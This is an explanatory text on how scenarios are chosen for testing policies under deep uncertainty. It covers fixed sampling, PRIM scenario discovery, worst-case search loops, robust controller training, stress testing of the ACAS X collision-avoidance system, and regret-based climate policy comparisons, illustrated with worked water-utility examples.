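With a fixed set of scenarios, every policy faces the same test. Gerst, Wang and Borsuk (2013), in *Discovering plausible energy and economic futures under global change*, describe a small group of well-defined scenarios as standard reference cases for judging candidate policies. For example, if a reservoir passes in more of these scenarios than a conservation programme does, the reason cannot be that the reservoir was tested in easier ones.

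Fixed scenarios also have a practical benefit, which is that analysts can reuse them to test new policies. The Lake Mead study tested 463 policies in 500 scenarios, producing 231,500 results. Adding one policy takes another 500 runs. If the scenarios changed with the shortlist, the analysts would also have to run the other 463 policies through every new scenario. This matters on the Colorado, where states, tribes and water utilities were likely to propose their own policies during the federal review of the river's rules.

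The organisers can also publish a fixed set of scenarios before anyone submits a policy, as some bank supervisors do. Outsiders can then check that nobody dropped a hard scenario after seeing a favoured policy fail in it. But designers can still tune their policies to the published scenarios.

### Wasted runs and missed failures

Blind selection uses many of its runs on scenarios in which nothing fails. If the utility tests its reservoir in 1,000 scenarios spread evenly over the square, the reservoir will cope in about 800 of them. Those passes count towards the score, and some help to locate the edge of the failure region. But engineers who want to know what goes wrong at d = 0.95 learn little from hundreds of runs with mild droughts.

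Missing a failure altogether is worse. Let p be the share of the scenario space that a policy's failure region takes up. One random scenario misses the region with probability 1 − p, so n independent random scenarios all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A policy that fails only when three independent factors are all in the worst tenth of their ranges has a failure region of 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). A planner might well want to know about a region this small, but a test with 1,000 random scenarios misses it about 37% of the time.

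| Failure region | 50 scenarios | 500 scenarios | 1,000 scenarios | 5,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 61% | 0.7% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |

The analyst needs about 3,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of hitting a region of 0.1% at least once. The expected number of hits is then only three, too few to work out what the failures have in common. To expect 20 failures, the analyst must run 20,000 scenarios.

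Latin hypercube sampling improves these odds when the failure depends on a single factor, because at least one scenario must fall in the worst slice of that factor's range. When the failure depends on several factors, as in the example with three, the formula is still a reasonable approximation.

Emulators can run 20,000 scenarios with little compute, but they can still miss what happens in a small region of the scenario space. An emulator learns from runs of the full model, and 500 random runs would all miss a region covering 0.1% of the space about 61% of the time. If the model's behaviour changes abruptly there, the emulator has no example of the change to learn from. The kind that Burton and colleagues used assigns more uncertainty to predictions far from any completed run, so an analyst who checks the uncertainty can see where to add runs.

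The share p also measures how large a failure region is, not how likely it is. A region can fill 0.1% of the chosen ranges and still contain the future that most experts expect. If none of the scenarios falls in that region, reweighting them afterwards cannot account for it.

### Why a fixed set is not a neutral one

A blind set still reflects the judgement of whoever chose the factors and their ranges. In the utility's square, the reservoir fails in 20% of the space and the conservation programme in 30%, so the reservoir looks more robust. Suppose a hydrologist had argued for including worse droughts before any testing, and had raised the upper limit of d from 1 to 1.25. The reservoir would then fail in 36% of the space (0.45/1.25) and the conservation programme still in 30%, so the conservation programme would look more robust, although both sets are blind and evenly spread. In their study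 of a lake, McPhail and colleagues found that the choice of scenarios affected rankings less than scores, but its effect on rankings may be larger in other cases.

This difficulty arises in the power-sector study. As more solar farms sell electricity at the same sunny hours, they push down the price each receives, which energy economists call cannibalisation. Burton and colleagues found little research on the size of this effect outside Europe and the United States, so they chose a very wide range, in which a 1% rise in solar's market share could reduce the value of its electricity by anything from 0.2% to 3.3%. They acknowledge that such wide ranges could overstate the benefits of stricter policy. Restrictions on fossil fuels held up better than subsidies and carbon prices when cannibalisation was high, so extending the range upward adds scenarios that favour restrictions. A narrow range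 would have hidden that advantage, and existing evidence doesn't show which range is right.

Widely shared scenario sets involve the same kind of choice. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from a consortium of climate and energy modellers, describes the new global emissions scenarios that climate researchers will use in their next round of model comparisons. The highest-emissions scenario is lower than in earlier sets, and by a preliminary estimate even the lowest no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C. The same sea wall would therefore face lower emissions at the top of the range when tested on the new set than on the old one.

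## How are scenarios derived from the policy under test?

Analysts can derive scenarios from a policy by scenario discovery or by direct search. Scenario discovery tests the policy on a fixed sample of scenarios, picks out the failures, and describes the whole region where they occur, but it uses many runs on harmless futures. In direct search, an optimiser uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next scenario, to find the futures that hurt the policy most. This wastes fewer runs, but it produces single scenarios, and analysts then have to work out what they have in common.

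### From failed runs to a story

Planners who write narrative scenarios choose the drivers of change first and find out later whether the stories matter to their decision. Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, reversed this order for water management in California. They ran computer simulations many times, analysed the results statistically to find the scenarios that mattered most to decision-makers' choices, and drew the narratives from that analysis.

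A scenario found this way covers a range of futures, such as all those in which rainfall drops by more than a fifth and demand grows by more than a tenth. People can sensibly argue about how probable it is that the future will fall in that range. There is no point in asking the same about a single future with exactly 21.3% less rain and 12.8% more demand, because it has practically no chance of happening. This is one reason why such scenarios can, as Groves and Lempert put it, communicate quantitative judgements about uncertainty.

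The usual tool for finding the region is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm from 1999 that planners later adapted to pass-or-fail results. Suppose the water utility has a new plan that combines a smaller reservoir with a conservation programme. It tests the plan in 300 scenarios spread evenly over drought severity (d) and demand growth (g), both from 0 to 1. PRIM then works like this:

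1. **Label.** The analyst marks each run as a pass or a failure. The plan misses its target in 60 of the 300 runs, or 20%.
2. **Peel.** The algorithm draws a box around the whole sample and considers cutting a thin slice, often 5% of the runs, from each side. Here a slice is 15 runs. The slice with the mildest droughts contains no failures, so cutting it raises the share of failures to 60/285, or 21.1%. The slice with the worst droughts contains 8, and cutting it would lower the share to 18.2%. The algorithm makes the cut that helps most, then repeats the step on the smaller box.
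3. **Paste.** An early cut may turn out to have gone too far once the other sides have moved. After peeling, the algorithm tries adding thin slices back and keeps those that improve the box.
4. **Stop.** Peeling ends when no cut helps or when the box reaches a minimum size, perhaps 5% of all runs. Pasting ends when no addition helps.

The method is called "patient" because each cut removes only a small share of the runs. Getting from 300 runs to 50 takes about 35 cuts, so one unlucky cut has little effect on the result.

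### Coverage and density

Two measures describe how well a box fits the failures:

coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

density = failures inside the box / all runs inside the box

Suppose one of the utility's boxes contains the 50 runs with d above 0.6 and g above 0.58, and the plan fails in 40 of them. The box's coverage is 40/60, or 67%, and its density is 40/50, or 80%. Outside the box, the plan fails in 20 of 250 runs, or 8%. The rule "severe drought with fast growth" therefore separates the failures fairly well, but a third of them are outside the box.

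PRIM produces a whole series of boxes as it peels, and the analyst picks one. The utility's choices might include these:

| Box | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sample | 300 | 60 | 100% | 20% |
| d above 0.5, g above 0.4 | 90 | 54 | 90% | 60% |
| d above 0.6, g above 0.58 | 50 | 40 | 67% | 80% |
| d above 0.75, g above 0.73 | 20 | 19 | 32% | 95% |

The best box depends on its use. If the utility wants warning signs for when to start building a desalination plant, it needs high coverage, because a failure outside the box would come without warning. If engineers want a few scenarios for redesigning the plan, high density is more useful, since the plan does not fail in 40% of the runs in the widest of the three smaller boxes. The analyst could also run PRIM again on the 250 runs outside the middle box to see whether the 20 remaining failures have a different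 cause.

A box also has to be easy to explain. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) found no agreed measure of this, so analysts use a simple count, such as the number of factors the box restricts. The paper cites advice to use at most three or four boxes, each restricting two or three factors. Such limits also help guard against false patterns. With thirty factors and only 60 failures, some factor will probably look relevant by chance, and PRIM may restrict it.

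### When the failures do not fit in a box

PRIM's boxes have sides parallel to the axes, but real failure regions often don't. If drought and growth can substitute for each other, the plan might fail whenever d and g add up to more than 1.3. That region is a triangle, and a box can only approximate it. Many models also include random events, so the plan can fail in one run and pass in the next under the same conditions, which may blur the region's edge.

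Ter Horst and colleagues tested whether more flexible algorithms perform better. They generated 10,000 points in two dimensions and marked those inside a known shape as failures, along with some of the points just outside to blur the edges. The shapes were a rectangle rotated by 45 degrees and a barbell (two circles joined by a bar). They compared PRIM with CART, which repeatedly splits the space in two along one factor, and with HHCART(D), a version of CART that can also split at an angle.

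| Shape | Algorithm | Coverage | Density | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | PRIM | 79% | 80% | 1 |
| Rectangle | CART | 70% | 86% | 3 |
| Rectangle | HHCART(D) | 80% | 84% | 2 |
| Barbell | PRIM | 68% | 93% | 2 |
| Barbell | CART | 77% | 90% | 4 |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 88% | 79% | 1 |

They concluded that PRIM still seems to be the best choice. On the rectangle, though, HHCART(D) slightly outperformed PRIM's box on both measures, so the case for PRIM there depends on how readable its result is. A single box with a limit on each factor is easy to discuss in a meeting. HHCART(D) needed two regions with slanted edges, which represent rules such as "0.6 times drought severity plus 0.8 times demand growth exceeds 0.9".

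Both shapes should be difficult for PRIM, which makes its results more impressive. But the researchers chose PRIM's boxes by hand from the series it produced, while CART gives only one answer for given settings. They also stopped at two dimensions, because they saw no reason in the results to take HHCART(D) further. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the algorithms would perform in a study with thirty factors and 500 runs, where they must first identify which factors matter.

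Nor can any algorithm of this type recover a small failure region that the sample missed.

### Interest rates in a supply shock

Researchers have also applied scenario discovery to monetary policy, where the policy under test is a rule for setting interest rates. *Scenario discovery to address deep uncertainty in monetary policy*, a working paper from the Dutch central bank, tests such rules in a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, a standard way of simulating how an economy responds to shocks. The researchers treated both the shocks and the model's parameters as deeply uncertain, and designed the scenarios around the outcomes policymakers care about.

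Those outcomes suffered most clearly when a negative supply shock, such as a jump in energy prices, hit an economy where prices adjust slowly, and the shock took a long time to fade. Inflation and the output gap (the difference between what the economy produces and what it could sustainably produce) then strayed from their objectives. This scenario combines an event with a feature of the economy that nobody knows exactly, which is how readily firms change their prices. A panel writing stories about the future would probably have thought of the energy shock, but might not have thought to vary the speed of price changes.

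Rules that responded strongly to inflation, and did not spread rate changes over a long period, contributed most clearly to price stability after such a shock. But a supply shock raises inflation while lowering output, so a strong response to inflation can deepen the output loss. A central bank that gave more weight to output might prefer a different rule in the same scenarios.

### Searching for the worst scenario

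Direct search does not need a large sample. The optimiser runs the policy on one scenario and uses the result to choose a more damaging one to try next. Bank supervisors use a related idea, the reverse stress test, which starts from a bank's failure and works back to what could cause it.

Finding one policy's worst scenario is useful for repairing that policy. To choose between policies, analysts can put the search inside a loop:

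1. Choose the policy whose worst result over the current scenario set S is best. Call this result the upper value.
2. Search the whole scenario space for the scenario in which that policy does worst. Call the result there the lower value.
3. If the two values are equal, or close enough, stop. Otherwise, add the new scenario to S and return to step 1.

Suppose the utility has four plans. The invented scores below give the percentage of years in which supply covers demand. The scenario space has only four points so that the answer is easy to check by eye, but the loop is meant for spaces with millions of scenarios, where nobody could fill in the table.

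| Plan | Average | Severe drought | Power cuts | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 98 | 62 | 97 | 90 |
| Desalination plant | 95 | 93 | 58 | 88 |
| Conservation programme | 92 | 78 | 91 | 66 |
| Mixed plan | 90 | 80 | 76 | 79 |

The utility starts with the average future alone and goes through four rounds:

| Round | Best plan on the current set | Upper value | Its worst scenario | Lower value |
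|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reservoir | 98 | Severe drought | 62 |
| 2 | Desalination plant | 93 | Power cuts | 58 |
| 3 | Conservation programme | 78 | Fast growth | 66 |
| 4 | Mixed plan | 76 | Power cuts | 76 |

The quantity the utility wants is the best achievable worst case:

V = max over l of [min over s of f(l, s)]

where l runs over all the plans and s over the whole scenario space. The two values in each round always lie on either side of V. The upper value cannot be too low, because a plan's worst result over a few scenarios is at least as good as its worst result over all of them. The lower value cannot be too high, because the utility could adopt that plan and be sure of doing at least that well.

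Adding scenarios can only reduce the upper value or leave it unchanged. The lower value can go down as well as up, as it does in round 2, so the utility keeps the highest one found so far. By the end of round 3, it knows that the conservation programme guarantees 66 and that no plan on the list can guarantee more than 78. If a gain of at most 12 points isn't worth more computing, the utility can stop there.

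These guarantees hold only if both steps find the true optimum. Suppose in round 3 the optimiser gets stuck at severe drought, where the conservation programme scores 78, and never evaluates fast growth. The lower value then appears to be 78, which matches the upper value, so the loop stops. The utility adopts the conservation programme believing it guarantees 78, when its real worst case is 66 and the mixed plan would have guaranteed 76. Any error from an incomplete search for the worst scenario makes a policy look safer than it is. An incomplete search for the best policy can make the upper value too low.

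A local optimiser, which moves in small steps towards worse results, can easily get stuck in this way when a policy has several separate weaknesses. Analysts reduce the risk by starting from many points, by using evolutionary algorithms that keep a varied population of scenarios, or by checking a grid if there are only two or three factors. Checking more points makes a missed scenario less likely, but it rarely proves that none was missed when analysts can run the model but not inspect it.

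The loop is a form of pool selection, so the final set depends on the shortlist. Severe drought, power cuts and fast growth each entered the utility's set because each was the worst scenario for a plan that the utility then rejected.

### The loop applied to automated controllers

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, built a similar loop for training automated controllers. A Markov decision process (MDP) models step-by-step control in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. In a robust MDP, the rules for how the state changes are uncertain, for instance because nobody knows a robot's exact mass or the friction of the floor. Most earlier methods treat the problem as a game against an opponent who can change these rules at every step. Zouitine and colleagues hold the rules fixed during each attempt.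 This is more realistic for a robot whose mass stays constant, and it lets them train ordinary controllers for one set of rules at a time.

One method starts by training a controller for one set of rules. It then searches for the rules under which the current controller does worst, trains another controller for those rules, and combines the two. In the basic version, each trained controller estimates the total score an action will lead to. The combined controller takes the lowest estimate for each action and picks the action whose lowest estimate is highest.

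Adding another set of rules cannot raise the lowest estimate, so the estimates fall until they settle. Zouitine and colleagues point out that they may not settle at the best achievable worst case. The loop stops when the search returns rules already on the list, even though rules the search never found might be worse or might lead to a better controller.

They tested the method on 11 tasks with simulated machines, each with two or three uncertain factors. They scaled worst-case performance so that a controller trained only under default conditions scores 0 and M2TD3, a leading earlier method, scores 1. Their loop averaged 1.88 when it used an evolutionary algorithm to find the worst case and 2.04 when it checked a grid. One version or the other beat all rival methods in 7 of the 11 tasks.

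The averages overstate how general the advantage was. Two tasks with a hopping robot produced scores between 4.6 and 6.5, and without them the averages drop to 1.08 for the evolutionary version and 1.22 for the grid. In one task with a four-legged robot, the evolutionary version scored −0.27, which is worse than training under default conditions alone.

In another task, in which a humanoid robot has to stand up, the training runs that stopped early ended with lower worst-case scores than those that continued. The researchers ran the training ten times, each time starting with a controller whose worst-case score was 5.67, in units of 10,000 points. In four runs, the search returned the same worst scenario after the next round of training, and the loop stopped with the score still at 5.67. The other six runs continued and ended between 6.88 and 7.46.

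### Searching for the likeliest failure

Safety testers often care more about the most probable failure than the worst one. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) looked for probable failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend when there is a risk of collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing ACAS X, and the researchers reported their findings to the developers. In September 2018, a standards body accepted ACAS X as the replacement for the existing system, TCAS.

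A scenario in this test is a second-by-second sequence of disturbances, here the manoeuvres that pilots make when they are not following the system's advice. The search gives each sequence a score:

score = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + (R if a near collision occurs, −d if not)

Here x₁ is the disturbance in the first second, p is its probability density, R is a bonus for reaching a failure, and d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so more probable sequences score higher. The distance d guides the search toward a failure before it has found one. If R is large enough, the search first looks for a near collision and then for a more probable one, without distinguishing a narrow miss from a direct hit.

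Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as software they could run but not inspect, so they controlled the simulator through its random seeds, the numbers that determine its random events. Replaying a sequence of seeds returns the simulation to the same point, from which the search can try a different seed. The search stores these sequences as a tree and runs more simulations on branches that have scored well, with some extra weight for branches it has rarely tried.

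The researchers took 100 starting positions for two aircraft from a statistical model based on US radar data, choosing ones likely to lead to trouble, and ran 2,000 simulations from each to search for near collisions. They counted a near collision when the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found one from 18 of the starting positions. For the other 82, they could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

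The failures were sorted by hand. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the model allows a pilot to react, so a pilot told to climb began from below the other aircraft. In another, one aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended steeply. In others, the pilot first moved in the opposite direction to the advice before complying.

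The researchers also adapted the method to compare two systems. It runs both in parallel on the same seeds and rewards the search when the new system fails but the old one does not. The utility would look for futures in which a proposed plan fails but the current one works. This is a quick way to find out what a change might make worse.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues later tested a version of ACAS X for small drones. They replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, and found that it worked significantly better. They prefer search to random sampling because, when failures are rare, random tests often need an expert to direct them toward likely problems, whereas an independent test is meant to find problems that nobody foresaw.

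### Where a choice flips or a policy stops working

Some methods look for the smallest change that matters rather than the worst scenario. Decision scaling finds the conditions under which the planner would choose differently, then uses climate information to judge how likely they are. An adaptation tipping point is the amount of change at which a policy no longer meets its objectives.

Suppose the utility's reservoir covers demand in 98% of years today and loses one percentage point for every 1% fall in rainfall. A desalination plant starts at 94% and loses only 0.2 points for the same fall. The two perform equally well when rainfall is down 5%, and the plant performs better if rainfall drops further. With a target of 90%, the reservoir's tipping point is an 8% fall, and the plant's is a 20% fall.

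The planner can then turn these amounts into dates. If rainfall declines by 2% a decade, the reservoir reaches its tipping point in 40 years, and if it declines by 4% a decade, in 20. The calculation is simple with one factor, but when several factors vary, the tipping point becomes a boundary through the scenario space, which analysts have to trace by sampling or searching.

### The objection that search finds absurd futures

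An optimiser that searches for harm will push every factor as far as the model allows, which may produce a future that nobody takes seriously. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into a driver's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid the crash, so the scenario cannot be used to judge how well anyone drives. Zouitine and colleagues suspect that a similar problem explains their poor results with the four-legged robot. In the worst case, the robot had almost no mass and the floor had almost no friction, and the robot's movements became so chaotic that the training data may have been misleading.

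Besides wasting attention, an absurd scenario can lead a planner to redesign a policy around it, which adds protection that nobody needs and may make the policy worse in ordinary years.

The simplest answer is to limit the search to plausible conditions. Limiting each factor separately isn't enough, because the optimiser can still combine all the extremes. Researchers who study robust MDPs face a similar problem when they let the rules for each situation take their worst values independently, which produces very cautious controllers. Some have reduced that caution by accounting for how the uncertainties are related. The utility could similarly exclude implausible combinations, such as a long economic slump with record growth in demand.

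Someone still has to set the limits of the search, and the result depends heavily on them. If a policy performs steadily worse as drought deepens, its worst scenario lies exactly on the drought limit. Raising that limit from 1 to 1.1 adds about a tenth more scenarios to an evenly spaced sample, but it moves the worst case to 1.1.

Penalizing unlikely scenarios avoids setting a sharp limit. Suppose one route to failure takes five unusual events, each with a probability of 0.1, and another takes two events, each with a probability of 0.01. If the events are independent, the routes have probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.0001, so a search with a likelihood penalty would rank the second route higher. The penalty works for aircraft because radar records show how pilots normally fly. Nobody has comparable records for estimating how a city's demand for water will grow until 2080, and under deep uncertainty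 the parties may reject any probabilities an analyst proposes. A rough agreement that some changes are more surprising than others might be enough to steer the search, but the resulting scenarios would depend on that agreement.

A penalty is also only as accurate as the probabilities it is based on. In the ACAS X simulations, pilots kept flying as they had intended until they reacted to the system's advice, so moving in the opposite direction to that advice carried no extra penalty, even though real pilots do not normally do this. The researchers recognised the scenario as very rare because they reviewed the results by hand, which is a good reason to have experts review what a search returns.

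Experts can also wrongly dismiss a future because they have never seen one like it, and they may be less inclined to believe a scenario in which a plan they favour fails. Analysts can reduce these errors by asking experts which conditions are plausible before telling them which policy failed, and by recording why they reject a scenario. Analysts can also test milder versions of a strange result. If the reservoir fails in an impossible drought with d at 1, and still fails at 0.9 and 0.85, the search has found a real weakness even though the original scenario was impossible.

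### How common is failure?

A set made up only of a policy's failures cannot show how often the policy fails, because every scenario in it is a failure. The figure of 18 in 100 counts the starting positions from which a search could find a near collision, so it is not an accident rate either. Lee and colleagues also report results from about 6 million simulated encounters that did not involve a search for failures. In these, a slightly different version of ACAS X had a near collision in about 1 encounter in 5,700, or 0.017%, compared with 0.022% for TCAS. The new system was about 20% safer than the old one, which the 18 failures could not have shown.

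Scenario discovery keeps the original sample, so the utility still knows that its combined plan failed in 60 of 300 runs. That 20% depends on the ranges the utility sampled, so it is not a probability. The same is true of a box's density, so a density of 80% doesn't mean the plan has an 80% chance of failing when drought is severe and growth is fast. The analyst can turn either figure into a probability by weighting each scenario by how likely they believe it is. This is harder with the output of a search, because the analyst also needs to know how likely the search was to pick each scenario, and most optimisers do not report this.

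## Does the choice of scenarios change which policy looks most robust?

It can, even when the policies and the model stay exactly the same. In the water utility's example, with drought severity (d) and demand growth (g) spread evenly and independently, the reservoir (A) fails when d exceeds 0.8, the conservation programme (B) when g exceeds 0.7, and the desalination plant (C) when g is below 0.25. How often each one fails depends on which scenarios the analyst uses:

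| Scenario set | Share of the square | A fails | B fails | C fails | Fewest failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole square | 100% | 20% | 30% | 25% | A |
| A's failures | 20% | 100% | 30% | 25% | C |
| B's failures | 30% | 20% | 100% | 0% | C |
| C's failures | 25% | 20% | 0% | 100% | B |
| Failures of A or B | 44% | 45% | 68% | 11% | C |
| Failures of A, B or C | 64% | 31% | 47% | 39% | A |

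Each of the three policies comes out best in at least one row.

### Testing on one policy's failures

If all the scenarios come from one policy's failures, that policy fails in all of them, so no rival can do worse. This is obvious in the table but easy to miss in practice. Suppose the reservoir is the utility's existing plan. Its engineers look for futures in which the reservoir fails, test two alternatives on those futures, and report that both fail far less often. The report is accurate, but almost any alternative would have produced the same result. It shows only that the two alternatives are more likely than the reservoir to cope if a severe drought comes.

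For any two policies, only the scenarios that separate them affect their order. A scenario in which both fail adds one failure to each count, and a scenario in which both pass adds nothing. So A ranks above B if

(scenarios where A fails and B passes) < (scenarios where B fails and A passes)

Over the whole square, only A fails in 14% of scenarios and only B fails in 24%, so A ranks higher. A set made from A's failures includes every scenario where only A fails and none where only B fails, so A cannot rank above B on that set.

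Such a set can also hide a bad policy. A cheaper, smaller reservoir that fails whenever d exceeds 0.6 would fail in 40% of the square, twice as often as A. But it would also fail everywhere A does, so both would fail in 100% of the scenarios drawn from A's failures and look equally weak.

### Pooling the failures

A shared set that contains every failure of A and B keeps the two in the right order, because it leaves out only scenarios that both pass. Within the set, each policy's failure rate is its rate over the whole square divided by the share of the square that the set covers, which gives 20/44 for A and 30/44 for B. These rates overstate how often the policies fail over the whole square, with A appearing to fail almost half the time, but B still fails one and a half times as often as A.

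Policy C fails in 25% of the square, but only a fifth of those failures, the ones with severe drought and slow growth, fall inside the pool. Its failure rate in the pool is therefore 5/44, or 11%, which moves it from second place to first. This could easily happen in a real assessment if the utility builds its test around two plans, a third bidder arrives late, and nobody looks for the third plan's weaknesses because the test already exists. Adding C's failures to the pool restores the original order (last row of the table). If the utility kept its original even sample, it already has results for A and B on that sample and only needs to run C.

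A policy added late doesn't always gain an advantage. If a larger reservoir failed only when d exceeded 0.9, the pool would cover all its failures, and its score would be comparable with those of A and B. Policies gain the advantage when they fail under conditions the pool doesn't cover, and these may also be the policies the planner understands least.

Pooling also stops working if the analyst thins the pool carelessly. Suppose the utility keeps only one scenario for each of the five patterns of failure. A fails in three of these scenarios, and B and C in two each. A has the fewest failures over the whole square but now looks the worst, because its failures overlap with both B's and C's and so split into three patterns. Weighting each scenario by the share of the square it represents corrects this. A's three patterns (alone, with B and with C) cover 9%, 6% and 5% of the square, which add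 up to its original 20%.

These results are about counting failures. Pooling also preserves a policy's worst result if the policy fails at least once, because its worst scenario is then one of its failures. Pooling may not preserve regret, however. If the target is 90 and two policies score 99 and 91 in some scenario, both pass, so the pool leaves that scenario out, even though the second policy's 8 points of regret there might have determined which one looked more robust.

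### When each policy gets its own scenarios

If the utility tests each policy only on that policy's failures, all three score 100% and the comparison is useless. But separate scenarios can be fair when the utility compares worst cases. In the earlier example with four plans, the reservoir's worst score was 62, in a severe drought, and the desalination plant's was 58, during power cuts. The scenarios differ, but each score is that plan's lowest anywhere in the same space of scenarios. Testing every plan in every scenario would give the same numbers, but the search is quicker.

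Someone who thinks power cuts are far less likely than droughts could reasonably object to this comparison. That is an objection to judging plans by their worst cases at all, and it would apply equally if every plan had been tested against every scenario.

The comparison is fair only if the search finds each plan's true worst case, or at least gets equally close for all of them. Suppose a plan's results are spread evenly between its worst result, w, and 100, and the analyst tries n random scenarios. On average, the lowest result found is

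w + (100 − w)/(n + 1)

Suppose the reservoir's true worst result is 62 and the plant's is 60. The analyst tries 99 scenarios on the reservoir, and the lowest result found is 62.4 on average. The plant's model is slow, so the analyst tries only 9 scenarios on it, and the lowest result found is 64 on average. The plant looks safer because the analyst tried fewer scenarios on it.

An unequal search is hard to avoid. An agency knows its existing plan better than a new proposal, so it has a better idea of where to look for trouble. A plan's opponents may spend months looking for its weaknesses. Giving every plan the same number of runs helps, but it still favours plans whose weaknesses are hard to find. A set of 1,000 random scenarios will expose a broad weakness but may well miss a plan's only serious weakness if it takes up a tiny part of the scenario space.

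One safeguard that takes little computation is to run every plan through the worst scenarios found for each of the others. This will show, for example, if the power cuts that hurt the plant also stop the reservoir's pumps. The extra runs can only lower a plan's recorded worst result, which brings it closer to the plan's true worst result. They won't uncover a weakness that only one plan has and nobody looked for.

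### Regret depends on who else is in the pool

When plans are scored by regret, each plan's score depends on the other candidates, even if the scenarios are fixed. In the first example, adding a third plan changed the desalination plant's score and moved its largest regret from the wet future to the very dry one, where the plant had previously been the best option and had no regret.

A scenario can also drop out of the comparison because every plan does equally badly in it. If all three plans had scored 40 in a severe drought, each would have zero regret there, and the drought would not affect the ranking. That is reasonable when choosing among those three plans, because none of them would help. But an analyst who keeps only high-regret scenarios would remove the future in which the city most needs a fourth plan.

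Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, used regret to choose how fast the world should cut its emissions. They built 100 models of the economy and climate by combining published components, including five projections of population, growth and emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming. For each model, they calculated the path of emissions cuts that would maximise expected welfare if that model were right. They then ran all 100 paths through all 100 models and measured each path's regret in a model against the path designed for that model.

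The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches full decarbonisation in 2050, while about 80% of the candidate paths take longer and 30% do not get there until after 2100. Under this path, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the 100 models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all path-model combinations, it averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C in the worst case. Minimising average regret also gives full decarbonisation in 2050, although the two paths differ later. When Rennels and colleagues gave every model equal probability and maximised expected welfare, the resulting path took nearly thirty years longer to reach full decarbonisation.

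The regret-based choices cut emissions fast because emitting too much causes much more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes about four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and about fifteen times as much at the extreme. Most of the highest regrets come from models in which warming does lasting harm to economic growth, so the case for the fastest cuts depends heavily on including those models. Economists disagree about whether warming does such harm.

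The candidate pool can also affect which policy looks most robust, because regret is measured against the best path in the pool. If the optimiser found the best path for every model, adding another path to the shortlist cannot raise that benchmark in any of them, but removing paths could lower it. For example, if a government considered only paths finishing after 2100, each would have lower regret in the high-damage models, because it would no longer be compared with the fast paths that do well there. This follows from the definition of regret and doesn't require another run of the models.

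The design also ties the scenarios to the candidates, since each model supplies both a future and the path that is best in it. An analyst who thought lasting damage to growth implausible would drop the models that include it. That would remove both the futures in which slow cuts do the most harm and the paths designed to avoid that harm, so the path that looks most robust would probably be a slower one. Rennels and colleagues expect that refining the range of plausible damages and economic futures would affect their results more than anything else.

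### Three ways to sample the same lake

The most extensive experiment on scenario selection uses a simple model of a lake into which a town releases phosphorus for 100 years. Each policy sets how much the town may release each year. Releasing less keeps the lake healthier but costs money. If phosphorus passes a critical level, the lake can deteriorate sharply. McPhail and colleagues tested 4,611 policies on three measures: the highest phosphorus level, economic benefit, and reliability, which is how often phosphorus stays below the critical level.

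They varied five uncertain factors, including how much pollution reaches the lake naturally and how quickly the lake removes it. They sampled 18,000 scenarios from these ranges in 300 sets of between 20 and 100, spread in three ways:

- Uniform sets covered the whole space evenly.
- Diverse sets clustered around four very different futures, as many climate studies do.
- Targeted sets ran in a line from the combination expected to be worst to the one expected to be best.

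They scored every policy on every scenario set with 11 robustness metrics, including the worst result, the average and the largest regret. Then they compared the sets in pairs to see how much the scores and rankings changed.

Switching from one type of scenario set to another often changed the scores by more than 10%. The spread of the scenarios mattered more than their number. The uniform and targeted sets gave the most similar scores, probably because both include good, middling and bad conditions for the lake, whereas four clusters can miss whole levels of performance. The differences were smaller for economic benefit, which changes smoothly as conditions change, than for phosphorus and reliability, which change abruptly once the lake passes its critical level.

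The choice of scenarios mostly didn't change the rankings. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings, was high for most combinations of metric and measure. One exception came from metrics that describe the shape of a policy's results, such as how far they lean towards good or bad outcomes, or that add up its below-median results. Those metrics also gave unusual rankings in the researchers' earlier work, even when every policy faced the same scenarios.

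Ranking policies by their best reliability result was another exception. In a favorable enough scenario, almost every policy keeps the lake below the critical level all the time, so nearly all of them tie at 100%. If one policy's best result then slips to 99% on another set of scenarios, it falls behind thousands of others, and tau drops sharply even though reliability has hardly changed.

McPhail and colleagues conclude that a planner would reach similar decisions whichever type of scenario set they used. That is plausible for this lake, but tau is weak evidence because it gives every pair of policies equal weight. The 4,611 policies form about 10.6 million pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.9 still leaves about 530,000 of those pairs in reversed order, and some of them could be among the top-ranked policies, from which the planner would choose.

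Rankings may also be unusually stable for the lake. If one policy releases less pollution than another every year, it should be at least as good for the lake in any scenario, so no choice of scenarios can reverse their order on phosphorus or reliability. A pool with many such pairs will produce stable rankings. The utility's three policies can't be ordered this way, because each copes with conditions in which another fails. The researchers also found all 4,611 lake policies by optimising for the same reference scenario, and they warn that a smaller or differently constructed pool might give different results.

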